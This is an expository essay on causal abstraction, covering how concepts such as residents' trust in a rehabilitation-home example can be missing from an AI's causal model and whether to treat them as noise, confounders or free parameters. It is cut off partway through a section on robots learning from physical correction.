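# Human concepts missing from an AI's causal model: noise, unobserved confounders or free parameters

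## Human concepts that an AI's causal model does not contain

A causal model describes what influences what in some part of the world, precisely enough to predict what would happen if someone changed something. Two models can describe the same place at different levels of detail. A nurse in a rehabilitation home might explain a resident's progress with three variables: whether the resident trusts the staff, whether they join the strenuous exercise class, and whether they recover. An AI system monitoring the same building might use thousands of variables, including heart rates, door-sensor records and medication doses. Causal abstraction is the branch of causal modelling that studies when a coarse model like the nurse's faithfully summarises a detailed one. Its standard definitions assume that anyone with the detailed model could work out the value of every coarse variable from it, which may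 not be true of trust.

AI researchers make comparisons of this kind in work on both interpretability and alignment with human values. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn the internals of a neural network into an algorithm that people can follow. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people mostly care about things they infer and never directly sense, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. An AI meant to serve those values then needs something in its own model that corresponds to the inferred thing, but its model may contain no such thing.

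### The nurse's model

The standard formal tool is the structural causal model. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) defines it by four ingredients: endogenous variables; exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; an equation for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its causes; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which supplies the randomness. Actions in the model replace equations, so they cannot change exogenous variables, which have none.

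Suppose the nurse's model has three endogenous variables, each either 0 or 1. Trust T is 1 for a resident who trusts the staff, and half of the residents do. Class X is 1 for a resident who joins the strenuous class; a trusting resident joins with probability 0.8, a distrusting one with probability 0.2. Recovery Y is 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.5T − 0.1X. Written as equations, with three independent exogenous inputs U₁, U₂ and U₃ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model is:

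- T = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6T, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.3 + 0.5T − 0.1X, otherwise 0

As a diagram, arrows run from trust to the class, from trust to recovery, and from the class to recovery. The chances of recovery come out like this:

| | Does not join the class | Joins the class |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the staff | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Trusts the staff | 0.8 | 0.7 |

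The class is slightly bad for everyone. Trust is worth a great deal more than the class costs.

An intervention, written do(X = 1), sets a variable by replacing its equation. The second line above becomes X = 1, and the other two stay as they were. In the home, this would mean that the staff enrol every resident, whatever the resident thinks of them. Observing X = 1 is different, because a resident who joined voluntarily probably trusts the staff. Four in five of those in the class trust the staff, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. Only one in five of those who stayed away trusts the staff, and their rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Under do(X = 1), half of the class trusts the staff, as in the whole home, and the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Under do(X = 0), the recovery rate is 0.55.

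So in the attendance records, class members recovered 20 percentage points more often than the others, but enrolling everybody would make the recovery rate 10 points lower than enrolling nobody would. Someone with the nurse's whole model can see why, but an AI whose model contains nothing for trust may be limited to the records of X and Y, which are not enough to explain the difference.

### The abstraction map and the consistency test

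To compare the nurse's model with the AI's, an analyst needs an abstraction map, a function that takes a state of the detailed model and returns values for the variables of the coarse one. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, a nutrition study records the grams of carbohydrate C, fat F and protein P in a restaurant dish. A scientist proposes to work with calories Z alone, so the map is Z = 4C + 9F + 4P. A dish with 50 grams of carbohydrate, 10 of fat and 20 of protein maps to 370 calories, as do many other dishes. The study also records the restaurant, which the map leaves out.

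In the rehabilitation home, the map might set X to 1 when the door sensors show that a resident is in the class, and Y to 1 when mobility readings pass some threshold. Translating these two variables poses no problem.

A map can exist and still be a bad summary, which is why the theory adds a test. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), under the name of exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain it as two routes from the same starting point. Pick an intervention in the detailed model. On one route, carry it out there, work out the detailed results, and translate the results into coarse terms. On the other, translate the intervention first, carry it out in the coarse model, and read off the results. The coarse model passes if both routes end in the same probability distribution for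 every intervention under consideration. In symbols:

τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

Here i is a detailed intervention, L(i) is the distribution over detailed outcomes after i, and τ is the abstraction map. ω(i) is the coarse intervention that corresponds to i, and H(ω(i)) is the distribution over coarse outcomes after ω(i).

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the test with an election. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The coarse model keeps only the three group totals and the winner. If an advertisement is aired in the detailed model and the votes are added up by group, the totals have the same distribution as those the coarse model produces directly. The example works partly because it allows interventions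 only on the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes is a valid intervention in the detailed model, but it is unclear which coarse intervention it corresponds to.

The calorie map could fail the test. If 370 calories of fat and 370 calories of protein affect body weight differently, then "set calories to 370" has no single consequence, and the two routes disagree for at least some dishes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaces exact agreement with a measure of how far apart the two results are. Its working example is El Niño, a pattern that summarises wind and temperature readings across the Pacific and gives climate scientists useful but imperfect predictions. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) treats one coarse intervention as a distribution over the detailed interventions that map to it, each weighted by how probable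 it was given its causes. "Set calories to 370" then means a draw from the 370-calorie dishes people actually order. Both methods can handle a coarse variable whose translation loses information, but not a variable that has no translation.

### Where trust breaks the definition

Geiger and colleagues assign every coarse variable its own cluster of detailed variables and put any that are left over in a separate cluster, which the map discards. This leftover cluster may be large or empty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through a model of thirteen variables in which a row of four has no coarse counterpart, and this causes no problem. But every coarse variable must have at least one detailed variable in its cluster, or the definition does not apply to it.

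Recent work has kept the requirement. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction, the version built on clusters, as perhaps the paradigmatic notion in the field, and it requires every coarse intervention to be the translation of some detailed one. In the nurse's model, the coarse interventions include do(T = 1), which makes a resident trust the staff. If the map gives no value for trust, no intervention on the AI's detailed variables translates to do(T = 1).

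Not every definition of abstraction requires each coarse variable to correspond to a cluster of detailed variables. In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions, Zennaro (2022) calls this requirement functional surjectivity and notes that two of the proposals he compares, including that of Rubenstein and colleagues, do without it. But Rubenstein and colleagues' map still sends each detailed state to a complete coarse state, so a coarse variable such as trust must receive some value even if no particular detailed variables correspond to it.

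One could try to satisfy that condition trivially by having the map return T = 1 for every resident on every day. Beckers and Halpern consider a manoeuvre of this form, in which they add a variable that influences everything else in a model and have the map always return 1 for it. The enlarged model passes the looser versions of the test whatever its equations give when the variable is 0, since that value never occurs. They find this unacceptable because the supposedly coarser model now covers possibilities with no counterpart in the detailed one, and they rule it out by requiring the map to reach every coarse state. In the nurse's case, the manoeuvre fails even without this requirement, because half of the residents in her model distrust the staff and a map that always returns T = 1 cannot reproduce that half.

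Trust is then an unmapped concept: a variable in the human's model for which the abstraction map gives no value.

### Why the map might have no value to give

The formal description is the same no matter why the concept is missing, but what an analyst should do about it depends a good deal on the reason.

The AI may fail to track something real, such as residents' trust in the staff. That trust affects how residents fare, but nothing in the AI's model varies with it. The effects of trust then appear in the model as unexplained variation that the exogenous inputs have to absorb. Zennaro notes that a definition without functional surjectivity would permit this arrangement, in which a factor that is exogenous in the detailed model becomes endogenous in the coarse one.

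Another possibility is that the AI tracks trust but nobody has found the mapping. Geiger and colleagues think that a concept typically does not correspond to a neat set of neurons, and they give a small example of how easily one can be missed. A small model computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. As an intermediate step, it rotates the pair of inputs through 20 degrees and stores the resulting two numbers, so the inputs 1 and 0 become roughly 0.94 and −0.34. A researcher who inspected the stored numbers one at a time would find neither input. Rotating the axes back recovers both exactly. Real networks have far more directions to search, and inspecting them neuron by neuron tends to fail, so researchers developed methods such as distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from data. A concept that is unmapped for this reason may be mapped next year, so the lack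 of a mapping does not show that the AI's predictions do not depend on trust.

The last possibility is that the concept refers to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Improving the AI's model or searching its neurons won't turn up the right variable, because ghosts don't exist. Trust seems much more likely to refer to something real, although the nurse could be using the word for several unrelated things.

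Wentworth separates the question of whether a person's concept corresponds to anything from the question of what it corresponds to. The concept of a ghost corresponds to nothing, whereas in the rotated-inputs case the concept does correspond to something, and only what it corresponds to is unknown. An analyst who looks only at the map finds no entry in either case, so she cannot tell whether the concept corresponds to nothing or to something not yet identified.

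### Removing the concept and testing the rest

If the gap cannot be closed, the models may still be comparable on the variables they share. The comparison requires removing trust from the nurse's model and then running the consistency test on the class and recovery. Marginalisation removes a variable from a causal model while keeping what the model implies about the others. Geiger and colleagues use it to drop detailed variables that the coarse model can do without. Here it removes a coarse variable that the detailed model cannot supply.

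The nearest published precedent is *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026), which fits several detailed models into one larger coarse model, each covering only part of it. In its example, an ecologist wants a model of deer, squirrels, predators and human hunting. One existing detailed model includes the hunters but no predators. Another includes wolves, eagles and two species of deer, but no hunters. The coarse model can't be an abstraction of either one in the ordinary sense, because each lacks variables corresponding to some coarse variable. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore let the map cover a subset of the coarse variables, project both models onto the variables the map relates, and require the causal structure to agree there. They then compare the two routes for every choice of causes and outcomes within that subset. The largest disagreement is the embedding error,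 and an error of zero means the models are consistent on the variables the map covers.

Applying this to trust combines existing parts for a use the original work did not address. The ecologist can learn about predators from the second model, but no second detailed model is available from which to learn about trust.

The test sets the detailed variables in the AI's model so that every resident is in the class, then translates the outcome. The recovery rate should be 0.45. If everyone is kept out instead, it should be 0.55. With no intervention, the translated records should show recovery rates of 0.60 inside the class and 0.40 outside it. Schooltink and Zennaro treat agreement on observations and agreement on interventions as separate levels of consistency, and an AI could easily meet one and not the other. If its model had learned the association between class and recovery from the records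 and encoded all of it as an effect of the class, it would reproduce 0.60 and 0.40. But it would give the same two figures under intervention, where the nurse's model gives 0.45 and 0.55. Each would be wrong by 0.15, and acting on them would mean enrolling people in a class that harms them.

An AI that passes the test has shown that it agrees with the nurse about the class, but not about trust, because the test covers only the variables that remain once trust is removed. A second nurse might think that trust matters more for attendance and less for recovery. By her account, trusting residents join with probability 0.9 and distrusting ones with probability 0.1, and recovery has probability 0.3625 + 0.375T − 0.1X. Half of the residents trust the staff, as before. Her model gives 0.60 and 0.40 for the records and 0.45 and 0.55 for the interventions, the same as the first nurse's. Without trust,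 the two models are indistinguishable, so an AI consistent with one is consistent with the other. Yet the nurses disagree about how much it would help to win over a distrusting resident. The chance of recovery would rise from 0.28 to 0.72 by the first nurse's account, and from 0.3525 to 0.6475 by the second's. These figures include the harm from attending more often.

The figures 0.45 and 0.55 came from the nurse's full model, in which every number was stipulated. For a concept that nobody can measure, such numbers are usually guesses, and an analyst working from the AI's side will not have them. But trust still affects both attendance and recovery after the variable is removed, so the analyst has to represent its influence in some other form.

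She can treat trust as independent noise, an exogenous input that affects one variable and is independent of all other inputs. Trust's effect on recovery then counts as luck, unrelated to who joins the class. She can also treat trust as an unobserved confounder, an unmeasured common cause of the class and recovery, which causal diagrams show as a dashed two-headed arrow between them. Or she can leave it as a free parameter, a quantity with a range of possible values but no probability distribution over them, in which case some of her answers will also be ranges.

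## What removing a variable does to the rest of a causal model

The analyst does not have to guess what should replace trust, because the nurse's equations determine most of it. Trust equals 1 exactly when U₁ is below 0.5, so she can write that condition wherever T appears in another equation. Let [U₁ < 0.5] be 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The nurse's three equations then reduce to two:

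- X = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6[U₁ < 0.5], otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.3 + 0.5[U₁ < 0.5] − 0.1X, otherwise 0

Once the variable is gone, the random term that determined it, U₁, appears in both remaining equations. A resident with a low U₁ is more likely to join the class and more likely to recover, but the model no longer contains the variable that explains why. In any model without feedback loops, marginalisation works this way because the analyst substitutes the removed variable's equation into every equation that uses the variable.

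### Counting the effects that remain

Removing a variable that affects no others leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose the nurse also had a variable for whether a resident sends a thank-you card, which depends on recovery. The card appears in no other variable's equation, so she can delete it without changing the rest. A theorem in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* covers this case, even if the interventions considered include some on the deleted variable. Making every resident send a card doesn't change anyone's recovery, so in the smaller model it corresponds to doing nothing.

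If trust affected only recovery, and a coin flip decided who joined the class, U₁ would appear only in the equation for Y, next to U₃. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2015) proves that a hidden variable with no causes and a single effect can always join that effect's error term without changing which distributions the model allows. Here U₁ and U₃ combine into a new random number V, and the equation becomes Y = 1 if V < 0.55 − 0.1X, where 0.55 is the average of 0.3 and 0.8. Trust has become noise, because V is independent of whatever decides attendance. The attendance records would show recovery rates of 0.45 in the class and 0.55 outside it, the same rates the home would get by enrolling everybody or nobody.

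In the nurse's actual model, trust affects both variables. The analyst could still try to treat it as noise, in either of two ways. She could give each equation its own independent copy of U₁, which keeps the nurse's numbers but cuts the link between attendance and recovery. Or she could fit a noise term for recovery directly to the attendance records, as if whatever decides recovery had no connection with who joins. Neither reproduces all four of the nurse's recovery rates:

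| | Records, in the class | Records, not in the class | Everyone enrolled | Nobody enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ shared by both equations | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Separate copy of U₁ in each equation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Independent noise fitted to the records | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Only the shared input works, and an input that two retained variables share is an unobserved confounder. Many textbooks require the noise terms of different variables to be independent. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their general theorem on removing variables would fail under that requirement, because removing a common cause usually leaves its effects with dependent noise.

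Latent projection performs the same operation on the diagram, without the equations. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from one retained variable to another through removed variables only, the analyst draws an arrow from the first to the second. She also draws a two-headed arrow between retained variables that share a removed common cause. In the nurse's diagram, this keeps the arrow from the class to recovery and adds a two-headed arrow between them.

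The original version of latent projection, due to Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl, joined variables only in pairs. Evans shows that pairs are not enough once a hidden cause has three effects. For example, three yes-or-no variables might always agree, with all three yes half the time and all three no the other half. One hidden coin flip that affects all three can produce this pattern, but three independent hidden causes, each shared by a different pair, cannot. If trust also influenced whether residents took their medication, the analyst would need a single connection joining all three of its effects. Evans introduces a type of diagram that has such connections.

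A two-headed arrow doesn't identify the hidden cause. Physical strength probably also affects both attendance and recovery, and if the AI's model lacked that as well, the diagram would look the same. Evans proves that if one hidden variable affects every variable that another hidden variable affects, a single variable holding both their values can replace them. Evidence of a confounder between the class and recovery therefore doesn't show that the confounder is trust.

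### When trust has causes, or matters in itself

So far nothing in the nurse's model influences trust. Suppose she adds a variable S for staffing, which is 1 for the half of residents who see the same nurse every day, and that a regular nurse makes trust more likely:

- T = 1 if U₁ < 0.3 + 0.4S, otherwise 0

Half of the residents still trust the staff overall, including 70% of those with a regular nurse and 30% of the others. Substituting this equation puts S and U₁ into the equations for attendance and recovery. Arrows from staffing to the class and to recovery replace its single arrow to trust, because every retained cause of a removed variable gains an arrow to each of that variable's effects. The recovery rate would rise to 0.588 if every resident had a regular nurse, compared with 0.412 if none did, and the reduced model gives both figures without a variable for trust.

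Evans proves that this step is always available. For any hidden variable with causes, the analyst can connect those causes directly to its effects, delete the arrows into it, and treat what remains as exogenous, without changing the distributions the model allows over the retained variables. Here, only U₁, the variation in trust that staffing does not explain, becomes exogenous, so only that part can be treated as fixed background that no action can change. The new arrows represent the part that staffing does explain. An analyst who made trust exogenous and left those arrows out would conclude that a regular nurse has no effect on recovery.

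The same rule applies to values. If the nurse cares about trust for its own sake, as well as for its effect on recovery, then T appears in the equation for her utility, the number that scores how good an outcome is. This makes utility one of trust's effects, so removing T puts U₁ into the utility equation and adds an arrow from staffing to utility. Without that arrow, the model would undervalue anything that builds trust.

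Including utility in the model can also change which representation is correct. When residents joined the class on a coin flip, trust affected only recovery, so it could become independent noise. If the nurse also valued trust directly, trust would affect both recovery and utility, and removing it would leave a confounder between them. Residents who recovered would tend to have more trust, which the nurse would value in addition to the recovery itself, and a model with independent noise would miss that connection.

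### What survives and what is lost

The reduced model matches the full one on counterfactuals as well as on the four rates in the table. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that marginalisation preserves the observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions of the retained variables. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to the same individual under different circumstances. In the full model, a fifth of all residents joined the class and did not recover, and a twentieth of all residents joined, did not recover, and would have recovered if they had stayed away. So a resident who joined and did not recover had a 0.25 probability of being someone who would have recovered without the class. The two-equation model also gives 0.25, because for any values of U₁, U₂ and U₃, both sets of equations produce the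 same attendance and the same recovery, whether or not an intervention fixes one of them.

Bongers and his co-authors needed a harder argument because their models can contain feedback loops. If trust and mood each raised the other, they might settle at any of several levels or at none, and an analyst who removed both would have no single solution to substitute. Roughly, the condition is that the removed part must have exactly one output for every input, which is always true in models without loops.

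Evans proves that projecting a variable out of the diagram and then intervening gives the same diagram as intervening first. Intervening on the class deletes the arrows into it and detaches it from the two-headed arrow. U₁ then influences only recovery, where it acts as ordinary noise. This is why the second row of the table has the right figures for enrolling everyone and for enrolling no one, even though its figures for the records are wrong. Confounding by trust affects what people can learn from residents who chose for themselves whether to attend, but it disappears once the staff decide who attends.

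Without trust as a variable, the analyst can no longer represent do(T = 1). The randomness behind trust is still in the model as U₁, but U₁ has no equation for an intervention to replace. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* shows in a general theorem that removing any set of variables from a model without loops gives an exact transformation, the strict form of agreement between two models, provided that no intervention under consideration acts on the removed variables. The paper stresses that results like this depend on the list of interventions. If do(T = 1) is added to the nurse's list, the reduced model is no longer an exact transformation of hers.

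How much this matters depends on whether anyone could carry out do(T = 1) in practice. Staff can't set a resident's trust directly, but they can assign a regular nurse, and the reduced model still includes the effects of doing that if it keeps the staffing variable. It then has a counterpart for the nurse's belief about regular nurses, but not for her belief about how much it helps to win over a distrusting resident.

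### Selecting cases is a different operation

Marginalisation averages over trust, so the reduced model describes the whole home, with trusting and distrusting residents in their actual proportions. People sometimes hold a variable fixed instead, usually by looking only at cases where it has a particular value. Among residents who trust the staff, 70% recover in the class and 80% outside it, both in the records and under compulsory enrolment. This removes the confounding because trust no longer varies, but the figures now describe only half of the residents.

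Selection is often unintentional. Suppose the AI learned only from residents who agreed to wear a monitor, and only trusting residents agreed. Its model would give a recovery rate of 0.7 if everyone were enrolled and 0.8 if no one were. The nurse's model gives 0.45 and 0.55, so the two would fail the consistency test, although each would be right about its own population.

Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, study how hidden selection changes a causal model. They open with a mechanic who sees only cars that recently failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery and, independently, one in ten has a faulty starter. Charging every battery would leave 90% of all cars on the road able to start. Among the mechanic's cars, where faulty starters are more common,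 the figure is only 47%. Battery and starter are independent on the road but strongly related in the workshop, because a car that failed with a good battery must have a bad starter. This relation arises even though neither part affects the other and they have no common cause. Averaging over whether a car failed earlier gives the road figures, which are wrong for the mechanic's customers.

Chen and his co-authors obtain a model of the selected cases in three steps. They merge the exogenous inputs that selection has made dependent, give them the distribution they have among the selected cases, and then remove the selection variable by substitution. In a diagram, the new dependence appears as a two-headed arrow. So a two-headed arrow between the class and recovery could mean a hidden common cause such as trust, a filter on which residents entered the data, or both.

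The new model is reliable for interventions on variables that do not influence selection. For variables that do, the result depends on whether we select the cases before or after intervening. In the staffing example, if the residents who trust the staff now had no regular nurse, four in ten of them would no longer trust the staff, and the group's recovery rate would fall from 0.72 to 0.544. If we instead remove everyone's regular nurse first and then select the residents who still trust the staff, their recovery rate is 0.72. Trusting residents would recover at the same rate if everyone had a regular nurse, since staffing affects recovery only through trust. The first calculation measures how much the present group depends on its nurses, while the second compares two different groups of people and makes staffing look irrelevant. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary structural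 causal model of the selected cases can give the second kind of answer, and they advise against intervening on causes of selection in such a model.

### Where the analyst still has a choice

The nurse's diagram has arrows from trust to both the class and recovery. If the analyst accepts that diagram, removing trust from the model makes it an unobserved confounder. She can call it noise only if she denies one of those arrows.

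She may have grounds to deny that trust affects attendance. Perhaps the friendliest nurses work on the corridor nearest the gym. Residents there would trust the staff more and attend more often, but they would attend more because the walk is short, and trust would affect only recovery. An AI that tracked each resident's corridor could then treat trust as noise. The diagram could also be missing an arrow. A nurse who drew an arrow from trust only to recovery might have overlooked its effect on attendance, and an analyst who relied on her diagram would then treat a confounder as noise.

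It is easier to err by leaving an arrow out than by drawing one, because leaving it out asserts that an influence is absent, while drawing it only allows for one. Chen and colleagues quote Pearl's advice to assume a two-headed arrow between any two variables by default and to delete it only for a good reason. On that advice, an analyst who doubts the diagram should assume confounding unless she has a good reason to treat the missing variable as noise. Even a diagram she does not doubt leaves the strength of each influence open. The two nurses who disagreed about how much trust matters would draw identical arrows, so she could accept that trust is a confounder and still have to decide whether to put a number on its influence.

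## The case for treating the missing concept as noise

Every causal model leaves out some influences. A resident's recovery depends on sleep, diet and much else that neither the nurse nor the AI tracks, and nobody would call the nurse's model defective for putting all of that in U₃. An analyst who treats trust as independent noise does the same with one more omitted influence.

### Error terms as omitted causes

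Economists have long used an error term to represent the factors their equations leave out. In y = βx + ε, the outcome y is β times a cause x, plus the error term ε. *Causal programming* (2018) describes ε as all the additional factors that determine y but that the equation does not model directly. Anyone who knew all these factors could in principle work out exactly how y would respond to a change.

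The economist Trygve Haavelmo was among the first to treat such equations as predictions about idealised experiments. In 1943 he showed that least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data, gives biased estimates when two variables each depend on the other. If price and quantity each have an equation that depends on the other, then anything in the price equation's error term also affects quantity, the supposed cause. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) recounts the dispute that followed, in which some economists denied that a single equation from such a system describes cause and effect.

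Judea Pearl later turned the experimental reading into a definition. He calls y = βx + ε structural if, in an ideal experiment that sets X to x and any other variables to chosen values, the equation gives the value of y and ε does not depend on those settings. But ε may be related to X among people who chose X for themselves. The nurse's equation for recovery still meets the condition after she removes trust, even though U₁ also influences who attends. Trust can therefore be part of an error term in Pearl's sense without being independent noise.

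Pearl's general definition of a structural causal model, restated in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025), attaches error terms to every variable inside the model, so the practice is not limited to linear equations. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) still defines error terms as "aggregations of omitted causes". But independence is a further assumption in this literature. In *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022), the absence of confounding means that the treatment is independent of the error terms, and *Identification and estimation of structural vector autoregressive models via LU decomposition* (2025) takes a correlation between two error terms as evidence of a common cause. The tradition supports treating trust as part of an error term, but an analyst who assumes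 that the term is independent needs a separate argument for that.

### What the noise treatment gets right

Suppose the home has 100 residents and the staff keep letting them choose whether to attend. An analyst who treats trust as noise fits the equation Y = 1 if V < 0.4 + 0.2X, where V is a random number independent of attendance. She expects 50 residents to attend and 30 of them to recover, along with 20 of the 50 who don't attend. The nurse's full model gives the same forecast. This forecast is all a manager needs to plan discharge dates, and it stays right as long as residents keep choosing in the same way.

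The analyst's model also has only three numbers, the attendance rate and the two recovery rates, and the records determine all of them. A model with a yes-or-no variable for trust needs seven: the share of residents who trust the staff, an attendance rate for each of the two groups, and a recovery rate for each of the four combinations of trust and attendance. Attendance and recovery records still supply only three numbers, so the two nurses' conflicting accounts of trust could both fit the records. Someone who defends treating trust as noise can fairly ask what the AI gains from a larger model if it has to guess the rest.

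Treating the missing concept as noise sometimes loses nothing, as in the case where a coin flip decided who joined the class. For this to hold, the concept must affect only one retained variable, and no retained variable may affect the concept.

Random draws can even replace much of the detail lost from a complicated model. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim trained networks to generate pictures of coloured handwritten digits. Digit and colour were linked, so that zeros were red and fives were cyan. A network that had learned the causal structure should produce red zeros when asked for typical zeros, zeros of every colour when asked what happens if the digit is set to zero, and cyan zeros when asked how the fives would have looked as zeros. Their earlier method did this reasonably well when it summarised each picture in 16 numbers,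 but failed when the summary was a single bit. Their new method, which filled in the missing detail with random draws, worked even with one bit.

### The class appears to help

The fitted equation gives the wrong answer when the manager wants to change who attends. It estimates a benefit of +0.20, the difference between the 0.60 and 0.40 in the records, but the true effect is −0.10.

The gap comes entirely from trust. Trusting residents make up 80% of the class and 20% of those outside it, and trust raises the chance of recovery by 0.5. Trust alone would therefore put the recovery rate in the class (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.30 above the rate outside it. The class itself lowers the chance of recovery by 0.10, which leaves the 0.20 gap in the records. In an equation with no variable for trust and an independent error term, the effect of the class has to be the whole 0.20.

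If the manager relies on this equation and enrols all 100 residents, she expects recoveries to rise from 50 to 60, but they fall to 45. More records would not have revealed the error, because they would only have made the estimates of 0.60 and 0.40 more precise. Without the assumption of independence, she would have known that the same records were consistent with both harmful and helpful effects.

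### How many residents the class would harm

If the noise reading were correct and the class raised recovery from 0.40 to 0.60, the manager might still want to know whether it harms anyone. A resident is harmed if they would recover without the class but not with it. The answer depends on how residents' outcomes with the class are related to their outcomes without it, and no one can observe both for the same resident.

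Three equations illustrate this. In the first, a single random number V between 0 and 1 determines a resident's outcome both with and without the class, and the class adds to the values of V that lead to recovery. In the second, each resident has two unrelated random numbers, one for each outcome. In the third, a single V determines both outcomes, but the residents who recover with the class are exactly the ones who would not recover without it.

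| How a resident recovers | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| V < 0.4 without the class, V < 0.6 with it | 0 | 0.20 |
| V₀ < 0.4 without the class, V₁ < 0.6 with it | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| V < 0.4 without the class, V ≥ 0.4 with it | 0.40 | 0.60 |

All three use noise that is independent of attendance and give recovery rates of 0.40 and 0.60, both in the records and under intervention. The share harmed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.40, the share who would recover without the class. The figure of 0.16 follows if the two outcomes are independent, but they needn't be, even when the noise is independent of attendance.

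The same choice arises in econometric models. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* contrasts two cases. In the first, a person has the same error term with or without the treatment, so the treatment shifts everybody's outcome equally. In the second, each person has two errors that are correlated but not identical. More generally, the causal hierarchy theorem shows that data about one kind of causal question usually cannot settle a more demanding kind without extra assumptions. The assumption that noise is independent is strong enough for inferring the effects of interventions from records, but not for inferring their effects on individual residents.

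In the nurse's model, the class harms a tenth of the residents and helps none. The range from 0 to 0.40 happens to include the correct share harmed. But every version of the noise reading requires the share helped to exceed the share harmed by 0.20, so it wrongly implies that at least a fifth of the residents benefit.

### When lost detail depends on other variables

Trust is completely missing from the AI's model. More often, a coarse variable keeps part of what it summarises, and we have to ask whether the lost part can count as noise. Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstraction method keeps the retained part as an ordinary variable and turns the lost part into an exogenous input to whatever the variable affects.

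The running example has two insurance companies and three plans. A claim has a 0.9 chance of approval under plans 1 and 3, and a 0.1 chance under plan 2. Half of each company's customers have plan 3, which is expensive. At the first company, 40% have plan 1 and 10% have plan 2. At the second, 10% have plan 1 and 40% have plan 2. A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 into one category, "cheap", and wants to know what would happen if customers took a cheap plan. The merged category loses the most important detail, which is that the two cheap plans have very different approval rates.

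Projected abstraction fills in the missing detail at random, in the proportions each company uses. A cheap plan from the first company is plan 1 with probability 0.8, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second company it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* gives 0.596 for both companies together, which weights them 0.7 and 0.3. But the model in the example gives each company a probability of 0.5, so the answer should be 0.50.

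The draw depends on the company, so the noise is not independent. An analyst who assumed it was independent would put the chance of approval for any cheap plan at 0.50. That figure would be right on average, but too low for customers of the first company and nearly twice the true figure for customers of the second. In the original model, the company affects approval only through the plan. Once the plans are merged, the diagram needs an arrow from company to approval.

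Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for adding such arrows, two of which already came up when trust was removed completely. To apply them to the home, suppose the AI had a crude measure of trust that gives "yes" for both mild and complete trust, and that completely trusting residents attend and recover more often than mildly trusting ones.

- Causes of the crude variable gain arrows to its effects, since a regular nurse may turn mild trust into complete trust.
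- If the crude variable shares an unobserved cause with another variable, both gain a two-headed arrow to each of the crude variable's effects. A cheerful temperament might bring a resident more visitors as well as more trust. Visits and measured trust would then each be confounded with recovery.
- A two-headed arrow joins the crude variable's effects, since attendance and recovery remain linked among residents who all count as "yes".

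The analyst applies the rules until they add nothing new. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the resulting diagram has exactly the arrows it needs, in that dropping any of them would impose a restriction the coarse model might not satisfy. The lost detail is independent noise only if none of the rules applies. The variable must have a single retained effect and no retained causes, and it must share no hidden cause with another retained variable. The last condition is easy to overlook because a hidden cause is not among the variables the analyst is checking.

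A second image experiment tested what happens when an arrow is missing. Each digit influenced a coloured picture, the picture influenced a label for its colour, and the coarse model recorded only whether the picture was light or dark. A coarse network without an arrow from digit to label could not learn the correct answer. The errors of a coarse network with that arrow, which allowed the noise to depend on the digit, shrank as the sample grew. A network that used the full pictures also improved with more data, but its errors stayed larger because it had far more detail to model.

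### A robot that learns less from what it cannot explain

Noise can also be a reason for caution when robots learn from physical correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup and adjusts its behaviour when someone pushes it. The robot compares possible paths by a few weighted features, such as the cup's distance from the table. After a push, standard methods change the weights to favour the new path. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If her push also changes the arm's height, the robot may learn to carry the cup closer to the table, which she never asked for. This is the same error as in the manager's equation, where the effect of a missing variable is attributed to one already included.

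Bobu and her co-authors had the robot first estimate whether a push made sense as a correction to something it could represent. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares that with the actual push:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

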